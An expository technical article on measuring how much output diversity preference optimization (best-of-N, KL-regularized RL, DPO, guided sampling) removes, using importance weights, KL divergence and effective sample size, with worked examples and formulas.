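# Effective sample size as a measure of the diversity that preference optimization removes

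## What does preference optimization do to a model's outputs?

Preference optimization uses people's judgments of an AI model's outputs, during training or use, to change which outputs it produces. Developers ask people which of two answers is better, build a score from many such choices, and make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude went through this kind of training, and image generators use related techniques. Whatever the method, the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, so making one answer more likely makes others less likely. Much of what preference optimization removes is plainly bad, such as garbled text or wrong arithmetic, but it also removes ordinary variety and answers that some people would have preferred.

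### A distribution over whole answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and one is then picked at random according to those probabilities. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the example prompt "Please suggest a drink". If a model starts its answer with "Coffee" half the time and stops there in 60% of those cases, the one-word answer "Coffee" has probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. So for a fixed prompt, a model is a probability distribution over complete sequences, and *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets up the problem of steering a model in these terms.

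Any single long answer has a tiny probability. If each of its 200 tokens has probability 0.8, the whole answer has probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. The full distribution is too large to list, but anyone who can run the model can sample answers from it and compute the probability of any given answer.

Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule for choosing actions. The reference policy, p, is the model's distribution before preference optimization, and the optimized policy, q, is its distribution afterwards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which p comes from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, meaning further training on good example answers. This makes p a convenient baseline, but not a neutral one. It does not mirror the opinions of any population,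 and fine-tuning may already have narrowed it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that one version of the open model Olmo 3 lost variety in meaning mostly by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Comparing q with p does not count diversity lost before preference optimization.

### From many people's choices to one score

Preference optimization trains on a list of comparisons. Each comparison contains a prompt, the answer a labeler preferred and the answer the labeler rejected. Both answers typically come from the reference policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating these comparisons like the labels in a mathematical dataset, because people make these judgments under instructions, in a cultural context and often in a hurry, and two reasonable people may disagree.

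To turn comparisons into a score, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests that also serves for ranking sports teams. It supposes that every answer y has a reward r(y), a single number, and that the probability of one answer beating another depends on the two rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

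Here σ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 5 to every reward changes nothing. If the difference is 0, each answer wins half the time. If it is 1, the better answer wins 73 percent of the time, and if it is 3, 95 percent. The formula can also be inverted to convert vote shares into reward differences. A 51–49 split corresponds to a difference of 0.04, and an 80–20 split to a difference of 1.39.

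A reward model is a neural network that developers train to score preferred answers above rejected ones. It is often the language model itself with an extra layer that outputs one number. The training loss for each comparison is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences and cautions that the result is a proxy learned from comparisons, not an absolute measure of quality.

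The fitting procedure does not take into account who made each choice. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) illustrate the problem with a hypothetical chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If these users make up 80 percent and always prefer other content, while the remaining 20 percent always prefer the information about the grant, the fitted reward difference is 1.39 in favor of the other content. A population in which every user picked the other content four times in five would produce the same data and the same 1.39. The pooled comparisons alone therefore cannot distinguish disagreement between two groups from indecision within each person. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise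 Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) also object that fitting one Bradley-Terry model treats differences between users as noise around a ranking on which everyone agrees.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, a reward model fitted to pooled preferences ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average chance of beating the alternatives. This ranking may not reflect how much each user gains or loses. In the admissions example, it favors the chatbot's silence about the grant, even though the majority gains only a little from that silence and the minority loses a great deal. Aiyer and Shao show that repeated comparisons by the same user would reveal how strong each user's preferences are, but such data are scarce. LM Arena, a public site where visitors vote on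 pairs of model answers, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three per user.

Some disagreement between raters is less of a concern. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues for preserving minority views, but it also cites a 37 percent disagreement rate between raters in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset from Anthropic, and says much of that disagreement is probably random error. Where that is true, siding with the majority removes errors from the data.

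### Three ways to reweight the reference policy

A developer can use a score in several ways, and the importance weight describes the effect of each. The importance weight of an answer y is w(y) = q(y)/p(y), its probability after optimization divided by its probability before. An answer with a weight of 2 has become twice as likely, and one with a weight of 0.1 has lost nine tenths of its probability. The term comes from importance sampling, a statistical technique that draws from a distribution that is easy to sample from and weights the draws to represent a harder one. *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (He, Guo et al., 2026) applies it to language models. The weights average 1 over draws from p because q(y) = p(y)w(y) and the values of q sum to 1.

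Best-of-N sampling is the simplest of the methods and does not change the model itself. The developer draws N answers from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest reward. Suppose that p recommends coffee half the time and tea half the time, and that coffee has the higher reward. With N = 4, the procedure returns tea only if all four draws are tea. Tea therefore has probability 1/16 and a weight of 0.125, while coffee has probability 15/16 and a weight of 1.875. Best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards, so a 51–49 split among the labelers has the same effect as a 99–1 split.

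The second method, KL-regularized reinforcement learning, changes the model's parameters, and it needs a measure of how far q has moved from p. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. KL(q‖p) is the average of log w(y) over answers drawn from q. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, equal to about 1.44 bits. For the coffee and tea example, which has the same form as a two-outcome case that Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) work through in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, the calculation is short:

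KL(q‖p) = (15/16) × log 1.875 + (1/16) × log 0.125 ≈ 0.59 − 0.13 = 0.46 nats.

If q equals p, every weight is 1 and the divergence is zero. As N grows, tea vanishes and the divergence rises toward a limit of log 2, or 0.69 nats. For comparison, keeping only answers that together hold 1/e (about 37 percent) of p's probability, and scaling them up to sum to 1, gives a divergence of one nat. The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping p and q in the best-of-4 example gives 0.73 nats instead of 0.46, and the swapped figure grows without limit as tea disappears. Preference optimization normally uses KL(q‖p), in which an answer that has vanished adds nothing to the average, because q never produces it.

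The developer trains the model to maximize its average reward minus β times KL(q‖p), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Xiao and colleagues point out that if 51 percent of labelers prefer one answer and 49 percent the other, maximizing the reward with no penalty leads to a model that gives the first answer every time. Rafailov and colleagues also say that the penalty preserves variety, and that it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. With the penalty, the best possible q is the exponential tilt, which multiplies each p(y) by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The size of an answer's lead in reward therefore affects how much its probability rises. At β = 0.1, a typical strength, a 51–49 split among labelers moves coffee from 50 percent to about 60, whereas best-of-4 moved it to 94.

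Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a simpler method with the same optimum. Rafailov and colleagues solve the exponential tilt for the reward, which equals β log w(y) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels because the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards. This leaves a formula for the labelers' choices in terms of p and q alone, so a developer can fit q to the comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In effect, DPO fits the logarithms of the importance weights to the labelers' choices. The two methods have the same target if the Bradley-Terry model holds and the network can represent the best q. In practice, training with either method stops short of that target.

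Guided sampling comes from image generation. Diffusion models, a common kind of image generator, start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. Guidance adds a push to each step and requires no further training. Its usual target is a reward-tilted distribution, which is the model's own distribution multiplied by the exponential of a reward (*How to Guide Your Flow*, 2026). The most familiar variety, classifier-free guidance, uses no human votes. At each step, the sampler compares the model's prediction with the prompt to its prediction without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference. This roughly multiplies an image's probability by a power of how strongly the image suggests the prompt (*Beyond Pairwise Repulsion*, 2026). In practice, guidance methods that skip training do not sample exactly from their stated target (*Interacting particle guidance for sampling reward-tilted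 generative priors*, 2026). An early paper on the method, *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), warned that losing variety could do the most harm where parts of the data are already underrepresented.

All three methods therefore fit the form q(y) = p(y)w(y). The weight depends on an answer's rank for best-of-N, on its reward for reinforcement learning and DPO, and on a reward or the match with the prompt for guidance. In all of these descriptions, an answer with zero probability under p also has zero probability under q. For a language model trained by reinforcement learning or DPO, one can compute the weight of any given answer from p(y) and q(y), each of which is a product of token probabilities. Guided images usually don't allow such a direct calculation.

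### Three meanings of diversity

Diversity is a property of a set of outputs, and people who say a model has lost it may mean different things. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, distinguish lexical diversity, which concerns style and form, from semantic diversity, which concerns content. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) makes the same distinction and reports that researchers usually assess form by counting distinct short word sequences, and content by comparing embeddings (numerical representations of what sentences mean).

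The loss of diversity can differ greatly depending on whether we count strings or meanings. Suppose p contains twenty equally likely answers, ten recommending coffee and ten recommending tea. One optimized policy keeps a single phrasing for each drink, with equal probability. Another keeps all ten phrasings for coffee and drops tea. Counted by strings, the first policy loses far more diversity, since it has two possible answers left and the second has ten. Counted by meanings, only the second loses diversity, because it recommends one drink instead of two. The two measures can also diverge in trained models, where Karouzos and colleagues found that wording became more varied while meaning became less varied.

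The third meaning is representation of different people's preferences, which neither of the other counts captures. If 80 percent of the public prefers coffee and 20 percent prefers tea, a model that recommends them in those proportions is less varied than the 50–50 reference policy p, but it matches the public better. Tea is the minority-preferred output even though p produces it half the time. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55 percent of respondents choose a higher minimum wage, 20 percent education and training, 15 percent a universal basic income, and 10 percent lower taxes on the wealthy. A model that puts 99 percent of its probability on the minimum wage fails to represent 45 percent of the respondents. Proportional answers are not always the goal, however, and Rafailov and colleagues observe that if half of all people believe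 a misconception, nobody wants a model to assert it half the time.

Each importance weight applies to a single string. To find how preference optimization changes the probability of a meaning, or of the answers that a group of people would choose, one has to add up the probabilities of all the relevant strings under p and again under q. The KL divergence and effective sample size each reduce the weights to one number. Effective sample size is the number of equally weighted draws that a set of unequally weighted draws is worth. A single number can at best show how much of the original distribution is left, not whose part of it has gone.

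## What is effective sample size, and how does it measure lost diversity?

Effective sample size comes from importance sampling, which statisticians have used since the early 1950s. Suppose we want to estimate the average length of answers under q but have only n answers drawn from p. We give each answer yᵢ its importance weight, divide the weights by their total, and take the weighted average of the lengths. The estimate is Σ w̄ᵢh(yᵢ), where w̄ᵢ is the normalized weight and h(yᵢ) is the length or any other property. Normalizing cancels any constant factor in the weights, so we only need to know q up to a constant. This matters for the exponential tilt, because the constant that makes its probabilities sum to 1 depends on every possible answer.

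### What a weighted sample is worth

The weighted average is usually noisier than an average of n answers drawn from q itself, because a few answers with large weights can dominate it. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the standard way of expressing this loss to a 1992 technical report by Kong, which compares two variances:

ESS = n × (variance of the average of n draws from q) / (variance of the weighted average of n draws from p).

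If 1,000 weighted draws give four times the variance that 1,000 draws from q would give, they are worth 250 draws from q. The answer depends on h, so the same draws might be worth 250 for estimating length and 10 for estimating something else. In most applications nobody can compute the two variances. Practitioners use a formula that needs only the weights:

ESS ≈ 1 / (w̄₁² + w̄₂² + … + w̄ₙ²).

Suppose five draws have importance weights 2.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The normalized weights are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, their squares sum to 0.32, and the ESS is 1/0.32, or about 3.1. Five equal weights would give an ESS of 5, and a single draw with all the weight would give 1. Martino and Elvira (2026), in *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures*, point out that the sum of squares is also the probability of picking the same draw twice when we pick two at random according to the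 weights, with replacement. Here that probability is 0.32, so it takes about 3.1 such pairs on average to get a match.

Elvira and colleagues estimate that thousands of publications use the formula. Many concern particle filters, which approximate a changing distribution with a set of weighted samples. Martino, Elvira and Louzada (2016), in *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures*, describe how these filters often replace the set with a new, equally weighted one when the ESS falls below a chosen share of n. In reinforcement learning for language models, *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) uses ESS to check whether a few answers dominate an update when the answers came from an older version of the policy. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) reports ESS as a percentage of n for a similar comparison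 between a new policy and an old one. Both papers use ESS to check the efficiency of training. There is no established convention of using these standard formulas to measure how much of a model's output distribution survives preference optimization.

### From a sample to the whole distribution

ESS grows with the number of draws, so a comparison of p and q needs the ESS fraction, ESS/n. Writing the formula in terms of the original weights gives

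ESS/n = (average of w)² / (average of w²).

As n grows, the average of w approaches 1, because importance weights have mean 1 under p. The average of w² approaches E_p[w²], so the ESS fraction approaches 1/E_p[w²]. In the five-draw example, the squared weights average 1.6, and 1/1.6 is 0.625, the same as 3.125/5.

Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, give this derivation and connect it to the chi-squared divergence, which is the variance of the weights under p:

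χ² = E_p[(w − 1)²] = E_p[w²] − 2E_p[w] + 1 = E_p[w²] − 1.

So the ESS fraction for many draws is 1/(1 + χ²). It equals 1 when q and p are the same and falls toward 0 as the weights become more uneven.

The limit requires E_p[w²] to be finite. It always is if a language model's answers have a maximum length, because the number of possible answers is then finite. E_p[w²] can still be enormous, since the weight of a whole answer is the product of the ratios at each token. *Importance Sampling* (Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, 2015) shows that if a distribution consists of independent parts, the values of E_p[w²] for the parts multiply. If each of 200 tokens were independent and had an ESS fraction of 0.99, a barely noticeable shift in any single token, the whole answer would have an ESS fraction of about 0.13. Comparing ESS fractions between short and long answers is therefore misleading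 unless one allows for length.

### Why the fraction can stand for what survives

A hard filter shows what the number means. Suppose q discards some outputs entirely and keeps the others in their original proportions, and let f be the share of p's probability that the kept outputs held. Each kept output then has a weight of 1/f, and each discarded one has a weight of 0:

E_p[w²] = f × (1/f)² + (1 − f) × 0 = 1/f.

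The ESS fraction is exactly f. A filter that keeps a fifth of p's probability has an ESS fraction of 0.2, and about 200 of 1,000 draws from p pass the filter, all with equal weights. Agapiou and colleagues note that the ESS of a finite sample is exactly k when k weights are equal and the rest are zero.

Any other q can be described by the filter that would give the same ESS fraction. An ESS fraction of 0.2 means that the weights have the same mean square as if a filter had removed 80 percent of p's probability, even if q removes nothing. Suppose q quadruples the probability of some outputs, which held a tenth of p's probability, and cuts the probability of all the others by a third. No output has been removed, but E_p[w²] = 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 4/9 = 2, so the ESS fraction is 0.5, the same as for a filter that removes half of p's probability. "Surviving fraction" is a fair name for the ESS fraction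 as long as one remembers that it refers to the equivalent filter.

### A family of effective sizes

Other formulas can tell the filter from the milder reweighting. Martino and Elvira show that the usual ESS belongs to a family with one member for each order α:

ESS_α = (w̄₁^α + w̄₂^α + … + w̄ₙ^α)^(1/(1−α)).

Order 2 is the usual formula. Order 0 counts the nonzero weights. Order 1 is defined as a limit, exp(−Σ w̄ᵢ log w̄ᵢ), which is the exponential of the entropy of the weights. As the order goes to infinity, the formula becomes 1 divided by the largest normalized weight. For the five draws above, the effective sample size is 5 at order 0, 3.9 at order 1, 3.1 at order 2 and 2 at infinity. It never rises with the order, because higher orders put more emphasis on the largest weights.

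Some measures of unevenness can't count samples in this way. Martino and Elvira construct one from the distance between the weights and a set of equal weights. When three of five draws share all the weight equally, the count should be 3, as it is for every measure in their family, but this one gives 1.9.

The order-1 version connects ESS with the KL divergence. For large n, each normalized weight is close to w(yᵢ)/n, so the entropy of the weights is close to log n minus the average of w log w. That average approaches E_p[w log w], which equals E_q[log w], or KL(q‖p). The order-1 ESS is the exponential of this entropy, so as a fraction of n it approaches exp(−KL). A KL limit of 2 nats therefore corresponds to 14 percent of p, and a limit of 5 nats to 0.7 percent. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, proposed this version of ESS for problems in which E_p[w²]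 is infinite.

The table compares the four versions for the two policies that order 2 could not tell apart.

| Order | Fraction for many draws | Filter that keeps half of p | A tenth of p quadrupled, the rest cut by a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | share of p that q can still produce | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | exp(−KL) | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1/E_p[w²] | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ∞ | 1/(largest w) | 0.50 | 0.25 |

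A hard filter gives the same fraction at every order. If the fraction differs between orders, q has changed the relative proportions of the outputs it kept. The table also illustrates the inequality E_p[w²] ≥ exp(KL), which Agapiou and colleagues state. The usual ESS fraction is therefore at most exp(−KL), but it can be far smaller. For example, if we know only that a model has moved 1 nat from its reference policy, its ESS fraction could be anywhere from just above zero to 0.37.

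Ecologists have long used the same formulas to measure diversity. The logarithm of ESS_α is the Rényi entropy of the weights, a generalization of ordinary entropy. In ecology, the exponential of this entropy is an effective number of species, called a Hill number after Mark Hill, who introduced these measures in 1973. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) covers the mathematics. A forest whose trees belong to five species in the proportions 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10 percent has 3.1 effective species at order 2. The order determines how much rare species count. Order 0 counts them the same as common ones, and infinite order counts only the most common species.

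An ordinary Hill number describes one distribution, while the ESS fraction compares two. *Hill numbers for organisms and observers in space* (Eguchi, Komori and Saigusa, 2026) defines Hill numbers relative to a reference distribution. With p as the reference, the order-2 number equals 1/(1 + χ²). At every order, the negative logarithm of the relative Hill number is the Rényi divergence, a family of distances that includes the KL divergence at order 1.

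In one of their models, animals move between sites with limited resources, and the fraction determines how many animals the sites hold. Here p is each site's share of the total capacity, and q is its share of the animals. If growth follows the standard logistic law at the same rate everywhere and no animals are lost in moving, the population at equilibrium equals the total capacity times 1/(1 + χ²). For example, if two sites can each support 100 animals but movement keeps three quarters of the animals at one site, the sites will hold 160 in total instead of 200.

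### How many draws from p can stand in for q?

A theorem supports the entropy version. In *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove that about exp(KL(q‖p)) draws from p are necessary and sufficient to estimate averages under q accurately, provided that log w is concentrated. Concentrated here means that for most outputs drawn from q, log w is close to its average, the KL divergence.

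The theorem has two halves. If n = exp(KL + t), the expected error is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2 × √P(log w > KL + t/2),

multiplied by the root mean square of h under q. The probability refers to outputs drawn from q. If n is only exp(KL − t), the plain weighted average, without normalization, fails even at estimating the average of a constant h = 1. The chance that it reaches 1 − δ is at most

e^(−t/2) + P(log w ≤ KL − t/2) / (1 − δ).

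When log w is concentrated, both bounds become small once t is well above the usual fluctuations of log w. Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove a version for normalized weights. They did not try to find the tightest bounds, so the theorem is a guide to the order of magnitude.

One of their examples is the number of heads in 100 coin flips, where p is a fair coin and q is a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, which gives an estimate of about 3,700 draws. E_p[w²] is 1.16 to the power of 100, or about 2.8 million, so an estimate based on the variance of the weights is far higher. Most of E_p[w²] comes from results near 84 heads, and q produces 84 or more only about once in a thousand tries. The usual ESS fraction is therefore sensitive to outputs that have become much more likely but remain rare, whereas exp(−KL) reflects the outputs that q typically produces.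 The figure of 3,700 is still rough, because the standard deviation of log w in this example is 3.9 nats, which means that one standard deviation multiplies or divides w by nearly 50.

The two approaches do not always differ this much. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) studied simulating very rare events and found that, as the events become rarer, both approaches give required sample sizes that grow at the same rate.

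The theorem supports interpreting the KL divergence as a measure of lost diversity. If log w is concentrated, the outputs that q usually produces have weights of very roughly exp(KL), so their total probability under p was very roughly exp(−KL). In the coin example, that is 1 in 3,700, while the usual ESS fraction is 1 in 2.8 million.

This reading fails when log w is not concentrated around its mean. Chatterjee and Diaconis describe a p that is uniform over many outcomes, say a million answers, and a q that puts just over half its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly. For half of q's draws log w is 13.1, and for the other half it is −0.7. The KL divergence is the average, 6.2 nats, which is far from both values. Under this reading about 500 draws from p would be enough, but p produces the favored answer only once in a million draws on average.

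The same example shows that an ESS estimated from samples can be far too high. The true ESS fraction is about 4 in a million, but 1,000 draws from p will almost certainly miss the favored answer. The weights will then all be equal, giving an estimated ESS of 1,000, as if nothing had changed. Chatterjee and Diaconis use this case to criticize a check based on the largest weight, but the usual ESS formula has the same problem. This is a serious concern for preference optimization, which may favor answers that the reference policy rarely gave.

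### Objections to the usual formula

Elvira and colleagues reconstructed the derivation that leads from Kong's ratio of variances to the sum of squared weights. They could not find part of this derivation in any published article, and they concluded that it relies on too many approximations. It ignores the bias of the weighted average, approximates the variance with a Taylor expansion, and then uses a second expansion to eliminate h, which leaves n/(1 + Var_p[w]). Kong and two coauthors conceded in 1994 that the discarded remainder is not guaranteed to be small.

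The formula's result can be too high or too low. It always lies between 1 and n, while the true ratio can approach 0 or exceed n. Elvira and colleagues tested the formula on estimates of the mean of a bell curve. When p had the wrong center, the formula overstated the true ESS, and the error grew as the centers moved apart. When p had the wrong width, the formula sometimes understated it. In similar tests by Martino and Elvira, orders of about 4 and 7.6 matched the true ratio better than the customary 2. Because h has dropped out, the formula cannot reflect how hard a particular question is. If p and q are identical, the ESS is n, but n draws may still provide almost no information about an answer that occurs once in a million.

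These objections matter more for judging an estimate than for describing how q differs from p. If we define the surviving fraction as 1/E_p[w²], we do not need Kong's approximations, and the chi-squared identity and the hard-filter result are both exact. Agapiou and colleagues also prove, without relying on Kong's derivation, that for any h between −1 and 1, the expected squared error of the weighted average is at most 4E_p[w²]/n, which is about 4/ESS for large n.

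One objection does apply to diversity. The formula depends only on the weights, so a thousand copies of a single answer with equal weights have an ESS of 1,000. Elvira and colleagues conclude that the formula cannot assess the diversity of a sample. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) makes a related criticism of Hill numbers, which treat all species as completely dissimilar, and develops measures that account for similarity. For a language model, the ESS fraction likewise treats two paraphrases as no more alike than two opposite opinions.

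### Moving away from p can add variety

A low ESS fraction shows that q is far from p, but q may be the more varied of the two. Suppose that p recommends coffee 90 percent of the time and tea 10 percent, and that q recommends each half the time. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for coffee and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for tea, so

E_p[w²] = 0.9 × 0.56² + 0.1 × 5² ≈ 2.78,

and the ESS fraction is 0.36. By the hard-filter reading, nearly two thirds of p has gone, yet q is as varied as a choice between two drinks can be. The ordinary Hill number measures this spread. At order 2 the effective number of outputs of q is 1/Σq(y)², which is 2 here, compared with 1.22 for p.

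The opposite change, from 50–50 to 90–10, has an ESS fraction of 0.61. If p is the 90–10 policy and q drops tea altogether, the ESS fraction is 0.9. This last change eliminates all variety, but by this measure it is the smallest loss of the three because tea was already uncommon under p.

The two measures agree when p is uniform. If p gives m outputs equal probability, E_p[w²] equals m × Σq(y)², and the ESS fraction is the effective number of outputs of q divided by m. Any departure from p then reduces the spread. For continuous outputs such as images, the two measures can disagree greatly. If p and q are bell curves with the same center and q has twice the variance of p, E_p[w²] is infinite by a formula from Sanz-Alonso and Wang. The ESS fraction is then zero, although q is wider than p.

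*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models may be less or more varied than the human-written or other target data they should match, depending on the model and the dataset, and that further supervised fine-tuning can correct both errors. The paper also cites evidence that preference optimization reduces diversity, so narrowing is the more likely explanation for a low ESS fraction after such training. Confirming this requires measuring the spread of p and q separately, for example by calculating the effective number of outputs of each.

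## How much diversity does best-of-N sampling remove?

Best-of-N sampling uses only the ranking of the answers, so if no two draws have the same reward, we can calculate how much of p's diversity remains without knowing anything else about the model, the prompt or the rewards.

### The weight of an answer

Let u be an answer's reward quantile, meaning the share of p's probability that belongs to answers with lower rewards. An answer at u = 0.9 outscores 90 percent of what the reference policy produces. The quantiles of answers drawn from p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Best-of-N returns an answer at or below u only if all N draws fall there, which happens with probability u^N. The derivative of u^N is the density of the returned answer's quantile. Under p that density is 1 everywhere, so the derivative is also the importance weight:

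w = N × u^(N−1).

With N = 16, the best answer has a weight of 16, an answer at u = 0.9 has a weight of 3.3, and the median answer has a weight of 1/2048. The weight passes 1 at about u = 0.83, so best-of-16 makes 83 percent of p's output less likely. Half of the answers it returns come from the top 4 percent of p's output.

The KL divergence is the average of log w under q, which is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. Since u has density N × u^(N−1) under q, the average of log u is −1/N, and

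KL(q‖p) = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The ESS fraction needs the mean square of the weights under p:

E_p[w²] = ∫₀¹ N² u^(2N−2) du = N²/(2N − 1), so the ESS fraction is (2N − 1)/N².

The KL formula is well known, and Beirami and colleagues cite six papers that use it. The ESS formula here comes from applying the standard definition to the same weight.

| N | KL (nats) | exp(−KL) | ESS fraction (order 2) | 1/(largest w) = 1/N |
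|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.824 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.529 | 0.438 | 0.250 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 0.160 | 0.121 | 0.0625 |
| 64 | 3.174 | 0.042 | 0.031 | 0.0156 |
| 256 | 4.549 | 0.011 | 0.0078 | 0.0039 |

For large N, exp(−KL) is about 2.7/N and the ESS fraction is about 2/N. All three measures halve when N doubles, because doubling N squeezes the weight curve into half the width at the top of the ranking and hardly changes its shape. Most of the loss comes at small N. By the order-2 measure, going from one draw to four removes 56 percent of p, while going from 64 to 256 removes another 2 percent.

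The order-0 fraction stays at 1 for every N because every answer above the very bottom keeps some probability. This is of little practical value, since best-of-256 multiplies the probability of a median answer by about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁵. The other orders differ by at most a factor of e, or about 2.7. The standard deviation of log w under q is (N − 1)/N, which is always less than one nat, compared with 3.9 nats in the coin-flip example. Best-of-N is therefore a favorable case for the theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis, and exp(−KL) fairly describes the diversity that remains.

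These figures describe the loss of reward ranks, but the variety of meanings can increase. Suppose 90 percent of answers sampled from p recommend coffee, 10 percent recommend tea, and every tea answer scores higher than every coffee answer. Best-of-7 sampling then returns a tea answer 52 percent of the time. The choice of drink has become more varied, although the ESS fraction for the individual answers is only 0.27.

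### What ties change

An answer that shares its score with others, or that p produces often, occupies an interval of quantiles instead of a point. Let F⁻ be the share of p's probability with strictly lower rewards and F the share with lower or equal rewards. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, give the weight for random tie-breaking:

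w = (F^N − (F⁻)^N) / (F − F⁻).

This is the average of N × u^(N−1) over the interval from F⁻ to F. Averaging makes the weights more even, so ties can only lower the KL divergence and raise the ESS fraction. The formulas that assume no ties therefore give the largest possible loss of diversity.

Beirami and colleagues prove this for the KL divergence. They assume that different answers have different rewards, so ties occur only when the same answer is drawn more than once. In the earlier example with coffee and tea equally likely and N = 4, the formula gives a KL divergence of 0.64 nats, but the true value is 0.46. The formula gives an ESS fraction of 0.44, but the true value is 0.57. As N grows, the true fraction falls toward 0.5, because coffee has half of the probability under p.

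Beirami and colleagues also bound the error of the KL formula by 2N(N − 1) × Σp(y)². The reciprocal of this sum is p's effective number of outputs at order 2. If p has a million effective outputs, the error for best-of-16 is at most 0.0005 nats. The formula is practically exact for a paragraph of text but can be badly wrong for a multiple-choice question. For such cases they propose an estimator that uses only N and the returned answer's probability under p. The estimator never exceeds the standard formula, and they conjecture that its average is at least the true divergence. The conjecture held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

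Long answers rarely repeat, but different answers can easily get the same score. The extreme case is a verifier that only passes or fails an answer, such as a set of unit tests for a program. Let s be the share of p's probability that passes. Best-of-N returns a passing answer with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N and leaves the relative probabilities of passing answers unchanged. The largest weight is therefore at most 1/s. E_p[w²] equals the average of w under q, which cannot exceed the largest weight, so the ESS fraction never falls below s. With s = 0.2, the ESS fraction is 0.51 at N = 4 and 0.21 at N = 16, and it stays near 0.20 as N grows further.

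Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, study a sequential version of this procedure, which keeps drawing until the verifier accepts an answer. If the verifier accepts a share s of answers, including any wrong ones, this takes 1/s draws on average. They show that the procedure exceeds any limit on E_p[w²] set below 1/s.

A reward model trained on preferences has no such floor, because its finely graded scores rarely tie. If a fifth of p's answers are correct and the reward model ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, best-of-16 already returns a correct answer 97 percent of the time. Raising N to 256 mostly selects among correct answers, based on whatever else increases the reward model's score. The ESS fraction at N = 256 is 0.0078, the same as for a filter that keeps about 4 percent of the correct answers and no wrong ones. The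 pass/fail verifier would have kept all the correct answers in their original proportions.

### A measurement on math problems

Schweisthal and colleagues computed the ESS of best-of-N weights on real model outputs. They wanted to estimate, from a log with one graded answer per prompt, how well best-of-N would perform, and they used ESS to check whether the log still contained enough relevant answers. They used 3,973 prompts from GSM8K, a grade-school math dataset, with three small language models and two reward models. For each prompt they stored 512 answers, treated one as the logged answer and used the other 511 to estimate its rank.

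With a single draw per prompt, the ESS was the full 3,973. Best-of-256 reduced it to about 25, and best-of-512 to about 10. The formula for the case without ties gives 31 and 15.5. The measured values are lower, and ties cannot explain this because they would raise the ESS.

The likely cause is that the weights were themselves estimates. With no ties, the estimated weight of a logged answer that outscores L of the 511 others is N × C(L, N−1)/C(511, N−1), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This estimate is right on average, but its noise makes the weights more uneven. At N = 512, the estimated weight is zero unless the logged answer beats all 511 others. With 3,973 prompts, the estimated weights should give an ESS of about 23 at N = 256 and 7.8 at N = 512, slightly below what the paper reports. Ties probably account for the remaining difference. Without ties, only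 one prompt in 512, or 0.2 percent, would have a weight above zero at N = 512, while Schweisthal and colleagues found 0.5 percent.

The measurement is good evidence that the formula describes real systems with few ties. It is weaker evidence about diversity, because ranks are evenly spread for any model and reward model. A model with varied answers would have the same ESS at the same N as a model with similar answers, provided that their answers rarely tied.

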